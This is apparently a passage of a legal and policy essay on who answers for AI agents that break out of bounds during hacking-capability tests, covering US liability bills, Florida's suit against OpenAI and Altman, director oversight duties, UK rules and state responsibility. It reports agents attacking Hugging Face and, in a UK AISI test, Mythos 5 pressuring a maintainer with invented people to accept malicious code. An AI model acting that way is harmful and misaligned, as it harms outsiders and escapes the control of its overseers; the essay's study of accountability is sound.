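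Fault-based claims are hardly better. To prove a negligent design, a claimant must normally identify a safer alternative that was available when the developer sold or distributed the product. The bill drops this requirement if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", which might help in an extreme case. A duty to warn makes little sense for a stranger who did not know about the test. A public promise about secure testing might count as a warranty, but only if a court treated a promise about the test environment as one about the model.

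Hugging Face might also be unable to sue under the bill, which gives that right to "an individual" or a class of individuals, along with federal and state attorneys general. The bill defines "person" to include companies, which suggests that "individual" means a human being. The heading of the main section refers to harm to a "business or consumer", so the sponsors may have intended to let companies sue, but a defendant would argue that the bill doesn't allow it.

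Other proposals have similar gaps. A discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would create much the same negligence, warranty and strict liability claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Landes reports in *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation* that a New Jersey bill would make chatbot providers liable without fault for injury "to a user", which would not include the owner of a hacked server. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act may come closer to filling this gap, since it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

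The gap matters more because the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, while experts warn that existing law may not cover rogue agents, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hawley has since joined the Democrat Chris Murphy in proposing the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill covers companies that run agents as well as those that develop them, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, so it could apply to a test of an unreleased model. But a victim would again have to prove fault, either recklessness or a failure to use reasonable safeguards. Congress could close the gap in the AI LEAD Act by adding the word "use" to "sale or distribution" and letting companies sue.

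## The case that executives and directors should answer personally

Shareholders bear a company's fines, while the people who approved a risky test may lose nothing. California's penalty against OpenAI could be $400,000 or $88 million, depending on how a judge counts violations. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI in June, puts the company's value at over $850 billion. A proportionate penalty for a person with $1 million would be about 47 cents at the lower figure and $104 at the higher one.

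A manager's interests can also differ from the company's. Suppose Larch, the invented developer, has a head of research who owns 0.1 per cent of its shares. Skipping a check of the test environment would raise the chance of an escape by ten percentage points, and an escape would cost Larch $100 million. The expected loss to Larch is $10 million, but her share is only $10,000. Skipping the check would also save a week, making her 20 percentage points more likely to earn a $100,000 bonus, which is worth $20,000 to her on average. She would therefore gain $10,000 on average by skipping the check, while leaving Larch much worse off.

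Economists often reply that a company facing a large enough bill will discipline its own managers, which assumes that its board has the power to do so. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023, after concluding that he had not been candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and four days after his dismissal he returned as chief executive under a new board. A board in that position would find it hard to punish a chief executive for approving a test.

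### Florida's claim against Sam Altman

The most direct way to hold an executive liable is to show that he or she took part in the wrongdoing. Neither California suit over the Hugging Face attack includes such a claim. The Attorney General of California blames an internal culture that put growth above safety, but does not name anyone who created it. He can still name people in place of the 100 unnamed defendants in his complaint. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he would have to show that each of them took part in or controlled the unlawful practices, because a senior job title is not enough.

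Florida has sued Altman along with OpenAI, over the released ChatGPT rather than internal testing. The state alleges that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, advised people planning violence and collected children's data, while OpenAI advertised it as safe. Nine of the ten counts are against both Altman and the company. They include deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, gross negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

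To win on the trade practices counts, Florida must show that Altman directly took part in the conduct or controlled it. To collect a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, it must also prove that he "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. This is easier to prove than the knowledge that California's hacking statute requires, because it is enough to show that a chief executive in his position ought to have known. Gross negligence is harder to prove, because the state must show a conscious disregard for other people's safety.

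Florida's most specific allegation concerns OpenAI's 2024 release of GPT-4o. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI moved the launch up to the day before a Google release and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation, and that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who asked for more time. Florida also alleges that in December 2022 he told directors that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model, when it had not approved some of them. The state took much of this from press interviews and former insiders, so it will need witnesses or company documents to prove it. Altman has called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person".

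A case over internal testing would need evidence like the GPT-4o allegation, which identifies a decision, the person who made it and the warning that person had received. In its published chronology of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI says it resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July but does not name the person who approved this. Until a subpoena or a witness supplies the name, a plaintiff could allege only that Altman ran the company, and that claim would probably not survive a motion to dismiss.

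Altman also has a defence that the company lacks. He lives in California, and Florida's courts generally do not take jurisdiction over an out-of-state executive for what he did on his company's behalf at headquarters. The Florida Supreme Court applied this rule in 1993 to the president of the company behind 7-Eleven. The rule has an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct, but Florida brought its one fraud count only against OpenAI. To use the exception, Florida will have to argue that the other counts describe intentional misconduct by Altman.

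Much of the dispute so far has been over which court should hear the case. A federal judge returned it to state court in September, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). By mid-November, Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) listed no ruling on the merits. Florida prosecutors are also running a criminal investigation, which they opened after reading a gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

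### A request to stop internal development

On 28 September, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent outside safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The June complaint had not sought any such restriction; its requests concerned ChatGPT's marketing, warnings and treatment of children.

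Much of the new evidence came from internal systems. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that the motion cites intrusions into outside servers and government websites, some of which happened without OpenAI's knowledge. Florida also cited statements by OpenAI's Altman and other technology leaders that countries needed to work together on AI safety, and said that they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* reports that the attorney general, James Uthmeier, invited Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models, and that safety rules should apply to the whole industry.

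The request fits poorly with the claims behind it. Florida's trade practices statute covers "trade or commerce", and a company testing a system internally offers nothing to consumers. The defective design claim concerns ChatGPT as it leaves OpenAI's control, and OpenAI does not intend an internal system to leave its control. Public nuisance is a better basis because it does not require a sale, but the state would have to show that tests on computers elsewhere endanger the public in Florida. A county judge may also hesitate to stop a California company's research because of a lawsuit about a chatbot.

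If the court did grant the order, it would bind more people than the named defendants, because an injunction against a company also binds its officers and employees once they know of it. A judge can fine or jail any of them for contempt of court if they deliberately cause the company to disobey. The same would be true of an injunction in either California suit. A state can therefore make executives personally answerable for future tests without proving that any of them was to blame for an earlier one.

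### What directors must do about warnings

Directors seldom help run a test, so a claim against them is more likely to concern what they failed to find out. OpenAI's companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts developed the duty of oversight in a case about Caremark. The health-care company had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after its employees paid doctors kickbacks for referring patients. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. He also called a claim for breach of this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

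The Delaware Supreme Court restated the test in 2006. Directors are liable if they made no effort to have a reporting system, or if they had one and consciously ignored its reports. Either way, the plaintiff must prove bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. A board that tried but did badly is not liable, even if it was seriously careless.

For more than two decades shareholders lost almost all of these cases. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) improved their chances. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products containing listeria, and three people died. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report such findings to it. The company argued that it had followed government food regulations. The court said that following them did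 not show that the directors had tried to monitor food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

Two years later a Delaware judge applied this reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The judge let shareholders proceed with claims of both kinds of failure. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. It also treated the first crash, in October 2018, largely as a public relations problem until the second crash in March 2019.

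Officers owe the duty too. In 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that the company's former head of human resources had to watch for problems in his own area and report serious ones to his superiors. This could matter to AI developers because a head of research or security will see an alert long before a director does. Laster later dismissed the claim against the McDonald's directors, who had been told of the harassment and had responded.

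### If the board knew that agents had escaped

For a company that tests whether its models can break into computers, containing those models during tests is surely mission critical. Whether OpenAI's directors neglected containment depends on what they heard about the escapes between May and early July, which nobody outside the company knows.

Suppose first that nobody told the directors about any of this. A shareholder could rely on *Marchand* and argue that a careful board would have required reports of every escape. OpenAI has a much better answer than Blue Bell had, because it already had a safety committee. The shareholder would have to show that the committee did no real oversight, for example with minutes from the spring that never mention test environments.

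If managers did tell the directors in early July, the directors' liability would depend on what they did next. The law punishes directors for ignoring a warning, but not for responding to it badly. If the board heard that agents had taken over an internal service but asked no questions and let the tests resume, it would look much like Boeing's board after the first crash. But if it asked for a repair and was told that the service was offline and the flaw had been reported, it would almost certainly not be liable, even if the repair was inadequate.

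OpenAI says its incident-response leaders missed the significance of the earlier message board. That explanation wouldn't help the company much in a negligence case, but it's a strong defence to an oversight claim, because people who miss the meaning of a warning have not consciously ignored it.

The defence gets weaker with each incident. After 21 July, no director of a large AI company could plausibly say that an escape from testing was unforeseen. The Hugging Face attack may therefore expose directors to more liability for later intrusions than for the attack itself. In September, Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, said publicly that he did not think OpenAI was "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level", referring to catastrophic loss of control (WUSF, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026). A director who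 says this is not ignoring the danger, but a plaintiff could ask what his colleagues did after hearing it.

To hold an AI developer's directors liable for poor oversight, a shareholder would also need to identify a law that the company broke. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed an oversight claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was vital to the company, but the directors had not allowed it to break any law, and courts are reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk. An AI developer whose agents break into other people's computers is in a worse position than SolarWinds, which was itself a victim. But if nobody at the developer acted "knowingly", as California's hacking statute requires, its directors could still argue that the escape was only an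 accident in a risky business. A claim based on misleading public promises about secure testing might be easier, since it requires no such proof of knowledge.

### Who sues and who receives the money

Directors owe the duty of oversight to the company, so Hugging Face cannot sue for breach of it. The company can, but its board controls that decision and is very unlikely to vote to sue its own members. A shareholder may bring the claim on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. The shareholder must normally ask the board to act first, or show with specific facts that at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially. Most cases fail at this stage, before the shareholder can question a witness or demand internal messages.

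Delaware lets shareholders inspect some company records before suing, which is how the Blue Bell plaintiff learned that the minutes hardly mentioned food safety. In 2025 the state limited this right mainly to formal documents, such as minutes and papers prepared for the board. A shareholder could still find out whether directors discussed an AI system's escape, but would probably not see engineers' messages to each other about it.

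When shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf, any money recovered goes to the company. If OpenAI's directors paid $100 million, OpenAI would receive it and the organisations that its agents entered would get nothing. The suit also requires a loss to the company, such as a penalty, a settlement or lost business, and most developers have not yet suffered a large one over testing. This may explain why no shareholder suit over an escape from testing was publicly known by late November 2026, although one could have been filed without attracting attention. OpenAI and Anthropic also had relatively few shareholders before any stock market listing, and those investors had little interest in damaging companies whose shares they hoped to sell.

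Shareholders of listed technology companies have already sued over AI. On 11 November an investor sued 13 directors and officers of Alphabet, Google's parent, alleging "an unlawful business strategy" of training AI on pirated works and people's voiceprints (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training*). The investor says the board ignored red flags and brought on a "tidal wave of litigation" (Eslinger, 2026, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). The suit also connects the undisclosed legal risks to $169.6 billion of share buybacks (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*). In September three Microsoft investors sued over a licensing deal with the AI company Inflection, in a dispute about conflicts of interest (Adlin, 2026, *Microsoft Heads Face Derivative Action Over Inflection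 AI Deal*).

Neither suit concerns testing, but the Alphabet suit shows how a similar case might begin. It rests on the claim that the board is to blame for what lawsuits by outsiders cost the company. If the three companies whose systems Google's Gemini entered during a test won substantial damages, an Alphabet shareholder could argue that the board was also to blame for the failure to contain Gemini.

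### The food executive who delegated

Lawmakers can decide before any harm occurs that whoever holds a certain position will answer for it, rather than looking for the responsible person afterward. American food and drug law does this through the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *United States v. Park* in 1975.

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about unsanitary conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors later found rats in a Baltimore warehouse. The agency wrote to him again, and a second inspection found evidence of rodents. Park said he had passed the matter to subordinates he trusted and could not have done anything more constructive. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction. Prosecutors had to show only that his position gave him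 the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he intended the violation or knew of it, though he could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to stop it.

Park was fined $250 in total, but later defendants have received harsher sentences. Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, executives of an Iowa egg company, each received three months in prison over a salmonella outbreak in 2010, although they said they had not known the eggs were contaminated.

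The facts in *Park* resemble those of a developer resuming tests after an escape. The earlier letter mattered because Park learned from it that the people and procedures he relied on had failed once. An executive who knew that agents had escaped in May and June likewise could not assume that the same staff and test environment would contain them in July.

But prosecutors could not simply apply the doctrine to AI. Courts use it for offences that need no proof of intent, mostly in food, drug and environmental law, but the federal hacking statute requires an intentional or knowing act. Congress would have to create a new offence, such as running a hacking-capable model in a test environment that nobody had checked for open connections. Many lawyers object to imprisoning people for something they did not know about. Congress could answer much of that objection by limiting the penalty to a fine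 or a ban from similar jobs, and by covering only executives who had authority over the test.

### The British bank manager with a written job

The UK's Senior Managers Regime identifies the responsible person more precisely. Parliament created it after the financial crisis, when regulators struggled to penalise senior bankers because responsibility for decisions was so dispersed. It has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. A bank must give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities, keep a map showing who is in charge of what, and obtain a regulator's approval before the manager starts.

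If a bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area. The regulator must prove that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The original plan would have made managers prove that they had taken those steps, but the government dropped this requirement before the regime began.

A banking case is similar to the problem of outside evaluators. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that a supplier had built and run, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, a banking regulator, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without sufficiently checking them. Anthropic, Meta and Google all used test environments that Irregular had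 set up. Under a similar rule, a named executive at each company would have had to show what he or she did to check those environments.

The British approach suits AI testing better than the *Park* doctrine because managers know in advance what the job requires, are judged on whether they acted reasonably, and do not face prison for an honest mistake. But it needs a regulator with enough staff to approve appointments and investigate failures, and no country has one for AI developers. Regulators have also fined few senior managers since 2016, so the regime's supporters have to rely partly on the claim that written responsibilities make people more careful.

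### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI already has an unusual structure that should, in principle, put safety above profit. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Directors of this type of for-profit company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the business affects and a stated public purpose. The foundation held 26 per cent of OpenAI Group after the October 2025 restructuring, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk seeks removal of OpenAI's Altman, Brockman in lawsuit* (2026).

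The stated public purpose gives the public no right to sue. Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to outsiders merely because they have an interest in that purpose. Only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the company can sue over how the directors balanced the purpose against other interests. At OpenAI's value of $850 billion, that means shares worth $17 billion. If OpenAI lists on a stock exchange, the threshold will fall to $2 million of shares. Shareholders need no minimum holding to bring ordinary oversight claims.

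The more demanding promises are in undertakings that OpenAI gave to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, in return for their not opposing the restructuring:

- the foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can remove them;
- on questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission of benefiting humanity, and not shareholders' returns;
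- the foundation's safety and security committee oversees safety practices and can require changes, including halting a release that the company's own rules would permit;
- the committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, and may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.

These terms give the committee real power over a product launch, but it is less certain how they apply to tests. Halting the release of the research model that attacked Hugging Face would have achieved nothing, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The committee's power to require safety measures could reasonably extend to stopping a test, but that would help only if someone told the committee about an escape within days. The undertakings would be much more useful if they explicitly required this.

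Critics also doubt that the directors are independent. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of civic groups, asked California's attorney general in May 2026 to revisit the agreement. It said text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked the board, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The messages, which came out in a trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, do not prove that the present directors would fail to act. But the undertakings allow nearly all of the foundation's directors to sit on the company's board too, so most of the people supervising that board are also members of it.

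Only the attorneys general can enforce the undertakings. Because they also supervise charities, they can ask a court to remove directors who betray a charity's purpose. For many executives, removal would be a heavier penalty than a fine. California has not asked for this, although the defendants in its November suit include the foundation that was supposed to supervise the company.

Musk asked a court to remove Altman from the foundation's board, and to remove both Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as officers of the for-profit arm. Topky's *Miliardár Elon Musk prehral súdny spor so spoločnosťou OpenAI* reports that in May 2026 a jury found he had sued too late. The verdict therefore leaves open whether any of their conduct would have justified removing them.

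### A committee and an auditor under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on how they would police themselves. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump described it as morally binding.

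It might still affect directors indirectly through the duty of oversight. A board that agreed to create a safety committee and never did would find it hard to claim a good-faith effort. Once a committee exists, the auditor's reports will warn named directors of problems, so they can't later say that nobody told them. But the committee would also protect them, because a board that has a reporting system and reads the reports has usually done all that Delaware law requires.

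The accord doesn't require executives to sign personally, as the reform that made company accounts more reliable did. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years, or up to 20 if they did so wilfully. An AI law could likewise require a named executive to certify, before a dangerous test, that staff had checked the test environment and closed any route that an agent had used before. The executive would then have to ask the engineers for proof, and investigators would know whom to question.

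### Many contributors, and the junior one who gets the blame

A fair objection to personal liability is that no single person causes an escape. At OpenAI, different people trained a model to be persistent, switched off the safety classifiers, ran the internal software service, watched the alerts and resumed the tests. Each may have acted reasonably given what they knew. Punishing one of them could be unjust, and it might satisfy the public without changing how the company works.

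Punishment may also fall on the most junior person, whose mistake is the easiest to see. When the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized, the immediate cause was that an assistant boatswain was asleep when he should have closed the bow doors. The official inquiry found faults at levels up to and including the company's directors, who had not responded properly to requests for a warning light on the bridge, but no one was convicted. In OpenAI's case, the equivalent person is whoever was on call on 27 June and advised that the run need not stop. That person may have had little authority, incomplete information and reason to fear blame for interrupting an expensive test.

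This is a good reason not to rely on ordinary negligence claims against individuals, but it supports the British model. Under that model, a statement of responsibilities puts liability on the manager who had the authority to stop the test and the budget to secure it. The *Park* doctrine protects junior staff in much the same way, because someone without authority to correct a violation is not guilty. Larch would name one executive who must approve any test without safeguards and any restart after an escape. If an engineer forgot to close a connection, the executive would have to show that Larch had a check designed to catch such mistakes. Engineers who report a problem would also need legal protection against dismissal.

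Naming someone in advance could produce a more senior scapegoat. A chief executive might name a head of safety who has no power to delay a launch. Regulators can reduce this risk with two protections that a voluntary scheme lacks. They can refuse to approve anyone who lacks real authority, and they can hold the chief executive responsible for how the company divides up its duties.

### Who really pays a director's damages

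Even when a court or regulator penalises the right person, someone else may pay. Delaware lets a company reimburse directors and officers for legal costs and for damages owed to outsiders, if they acted in good faith. If Florida won damages from Altman for negligence, OpenAI could probably pay on his behalf. The company may not reimburse directors for damages they owe in a derivative suit, since it would be paying itself, but it may buy insurance that covers those damages. In the Boeing case the directors settled for $237.5 million, and their insurers paid all of it.

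Insurance policies normally exclude deliberate fraud and crime, but the exclusion usually applies only after a final judgment, and most defendants settle before then. Directors rarely pay with their own money. In one exception, WorldCom's former outside directors agreed in 2005 to contribute nearly $25 million of their own money, partly because the lead plaintiff insisted that they pay personally.

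Insurance has a legitimate purpose, because few sensible people would join the board of an AI developer if they could lose their homes over one bad test. Before covering the directors, an insurer may also ask how the company isolates its tests. But the company pays the premium, so a fully insured director has little more to lose than if only the company were liable.

Legislators can choose penalties that an executive can't pass on to the company or an insurer. British rules forbid a financial firm to pay, or insure against, a fine that the Financial Conduct Authority imposes on one of its managers. Removal from office, a ban from similar posts or a prison sentence can't be passed on at all. Some of these penalties are far too severe for a careless test, but a ban of a year or two would be proportionate for an executive who restarted tests knowing that the route the system last used to escape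 was still open.

Companies could make part of an executive's pay depend on safe testing without waiting for a law. Suppose Larch may cancel $500,000 of its research head's unvested shares if an agent escapes from a test environment that she did not have checked. Skipping the check raises the chance of an escape by ten percentage points, so it now costs her a further $50,000 on average, far more than the $10,000 she stood to gain. The rule would work only if Larch could not make up the loss with a larger bonus the following year. American regulators already forbid listed companies from compensating executives for pay they must return after an accounting error, and a similar rule could cover pay lost over unsafe testing.

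## The case that the state shares responsibility

A government may have to answer for harm from AI testing if it ran the test itself, if it left private tests unregulated, if a test on its territory harmed another country, or if nobody else can pay. The case is clearest where the government ran the test, but each ground is separate, and a government can be at fault on one without being at fault on the others.

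### The UK institute's 122 runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the part of the British government that tests advanced AI models. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in a test of hacking ability had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July.

To compare an old practice network with a new one, staff set seven models a hacking challenge on the two networks, for a total of 122 runs. They deliberately gave the agents internet access, so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and had the developers' safety classifiers switched off. The agents therefore did not escape from anything. They also did not attack AISI's other systems.

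Reviewers found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one run in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one in 35. These rates don't reliably predict how often the models would do so elsewhere, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

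In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused. Agents also sent harmful files to strangers. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it says some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. It concedes that in several cases only an alert human prevented something worse.

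Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI then told GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, helped it remove what the agents had left behind, and published an account in August. It also said it intended to commission an independent review from METR. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests. On 23 October AISI published a further study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

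AISI found the problem within three days, whereas Anthropic took until August to find a break-in from January. AISI can also use national security knowledge in its tests that companies do not have. If governments stopped testing, the public would know little about dangerous models beyond what their makers chose to publish.

But AISI's own explanation would support an accusation of carelessness. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. Some task instructions contained a mistake that made the challenge look impossible to complete without going out of bounds, much as in OpenAI's test. The alarm came from general network security monitoring, not from a system for watching the test.

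The timing strengthens the case against AISI. OpenAI announced on 21 July that agents with their safeguards off had attacked Hugging Face, and AISI's agents began acting against strangers four days later. AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity, and a government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, had reported no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in its earlier tests. Those results were a reasonable basis for its plans until 21 July. After that date, a careful tester would have checked whether its own agents needed the open internet before starting another run.

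### Suing the Crown, or Washington

AISI is not a separate legal entity, so a victim in England would sue its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Until 1947 nobody could sue the Crown, the legal name for the British state, for an ordinary civil wrong. The Crown Proceedings Act of that year made it liable, as a private person would be, for wrongs by its "servants or agents", where agents are people acting on its behalf. The victim would therefore have to identify an official whose carelessness led to the harm, and the obvious candidate would be whoever decided to leave internet access open.

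The closest precedent is *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). In 1962 seven young offenders on a training exercise on an island in Poole Harbour slipped away at night, while the three officers in charge were allegedly in bed, and damaged a yacht. The Home Office argued that it owed the yacht's owners nothing, but the House of Lords held that officers who control dangerous people must take care to prevent them from harming those nearby. That reasoning could easily extend to officials who control a dangerous AI agent. It is harder to decide who counts as nearby, because the judges had in mind boats moored within reach of the island, and an agent on the internet can reach almost anyone.

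The department's best defence would be that nobody lost much. A maintainer who spends an evening arguing with invented people has lost time, but English negligence law rarely compensates for wasted time or purely financial loss. The defence would be much weaker if the maintainer had accepted the code and it had destroyed users' files. Even then, judges are reluctant to second-guess how a department weighs public benefits against risks, although they are more willing to find fault with how staff carry out a particular task.

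An American victim could not easily sue Britain in a US court. US law lets people sue a foreign state for some injuries suffered in the United States, but courts have required the whole wrong to take place there. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed an American's claim that Ethiopia had put spyware on his computer in Maryland, because part of the alleged wrong had happened abroad.

The US government is better protected than the British one. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue it for its employees' negligence, but exempts any "discretionary function". A claim fails if the employee had a choice to make and that kind of choice involves weighing public policy, even if the employee chose badly. A federal tester that left an AI system's internet access open because it thought realistic results were worth the risk would have a strong claim to immunity.

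This exception defeated claims by people who lived downwind of the nuclear weapons tests in Nevada. They sued over cancers they blamed on fallout, and some won at trial. An appeals court reversed the judgment in 1987 because how officials planned the tests and warned the public was a matter of discretion. The victims received money only after Congress created a compensation scheme in 1990.

The exception does not protect an employee who breaks a specific rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine because a federal agency had allegedly licensed it without the test data its own rules required. So if a federal tester skipped a network check that a binding rule required before each run, the victim could sue, but probably not if the check was only a guideline. This gives agencies a reason to avoid firm rules. AISI's guidance on test environments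 is not a binding rule, since it recommends fitting the environment to the test.

Strict liability for AI testing, such as Gabriel Weil proposes for private developers, would not apply to federal testers either. The Supreme Court held in 1972, in a case about sonic booms from military aircraft, that the 1946 act does not allow strict liability claims against the government. Congress would have to extend the rule expressly to federal agencies.

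A victim might prefer to sue the developer. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that both the developer and the deployer of an agent could be liable. Anthropic made Mythos 5 and let AISI run it without classifiers, so it had a part in what happened. But AISI chose the task, the open connection and the monitoring, and those were the choices that put outsiders at risk. It would be fair for the state to bear most of the loss in such a case. Otherwise developers would have a reason to refuse government testers the unrestricted models they need.

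### A government that knew and did not regulate

The argument against a government that leaves private tests alone depends on what that government knew. Experts at AISI told the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to *Early Edition* (2026), an Australian Strategic Policy Institute digest that cites the Guardian. That advice became public after the summer's incidents. There were similar warnings in Australia before the incidents.

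In August 2025, 64 specialists in AI and public policy assessed whether Australian law could deal with five threats from AI. Most found it inadequate for all five. The lead author, Greg Sadler, concluded that no regulator was addressing the risks of general-purpose AI, according to EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). This was a press release from people who wanted regulation, so the government had some reason to discount it, but it did put the gap on public record.

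The government had proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI but dropped them from its National AI Plan in December 2025. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that the government chose to rely on existing laws and set up an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million and no statutory powers. In *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes the existing protections as strong and promises to keep assessing whether they suit AI. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, welcomed this approach, arguing that AI has too many different uses for one new statute.

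Courts in Britain, Australia and the United States do not award damages for a legislature's failure to pass a law, and they seldom award them when a regulator exists but fails to use its powers. In 1984 the US Supreme Court rejected claims over aircraft that federal inspectors had certified after only spot checks, because the regulator had discretion over how closely to inspect.

European human rights law goes further when lives are at stake. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people living beside it, two years after experts warned the authorities of the danger. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible because its officials knew of a real risk to life and did not take the necessary measures. Britain is bound by the same convention. If its ministers ignored a specific warning that a certain kind of AI test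 could shut down hospitals, and a test then did so, the relatives of patients who died would have an arguable case. None of the known intrusions of 2026 resembles this scenario.

The argument for political responsibility is much stronger. Only a state can send in inspectors, stop a run or force a company to open its test records. Outsiders could not have done any of these things before July, and the victims did not know they were at risk. A minister who has the power to inspect and chooses not to use it should have to explain why.

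Developers cannot rely much on this argument in their own defence. Breaking into computers was illegal long before anyone proposed an AI regulator, so OpenAI already had to keep its agents off other people's machines. Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has insisted that AI companies must answer for their own creations, and would not accept "a bunch of agents" as OpenAI's excuse for the Hugging Face attack. The essay argues that politicians need only make the right people liable and can leave them to find the technical solution.

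That is a sound reply to a developer asking to pay less, but it does not excuse the state. Liability works only if somebody discovers the harm and can prove who caused it, and in 2026 that often depended on the developer's own honesty. However, a missing regulator does not always make a difference. Australia's abandoned guardrails would probably not have stopped a test that OpenAI, an American company, ran overseas. The US government had the best chance of preventing the June break-in.

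### When a private test crosses a border

International law determines whether the United States owes Australia anything. The usual starting point is a set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts and governments treat most of them as a statement of existing law, although the articles are not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state is responsible if an act is attributable to it and breaches an obligation it owes to another state.

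Attribution decides whose act it was. Several of the articles could in principle connect OpenAI's agents to the United States:

- Article 4 covers the organs of the state, such as ministries, police and armed forces.
- Article 5 covers bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that runs a prison.
- Article 8 covers people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.
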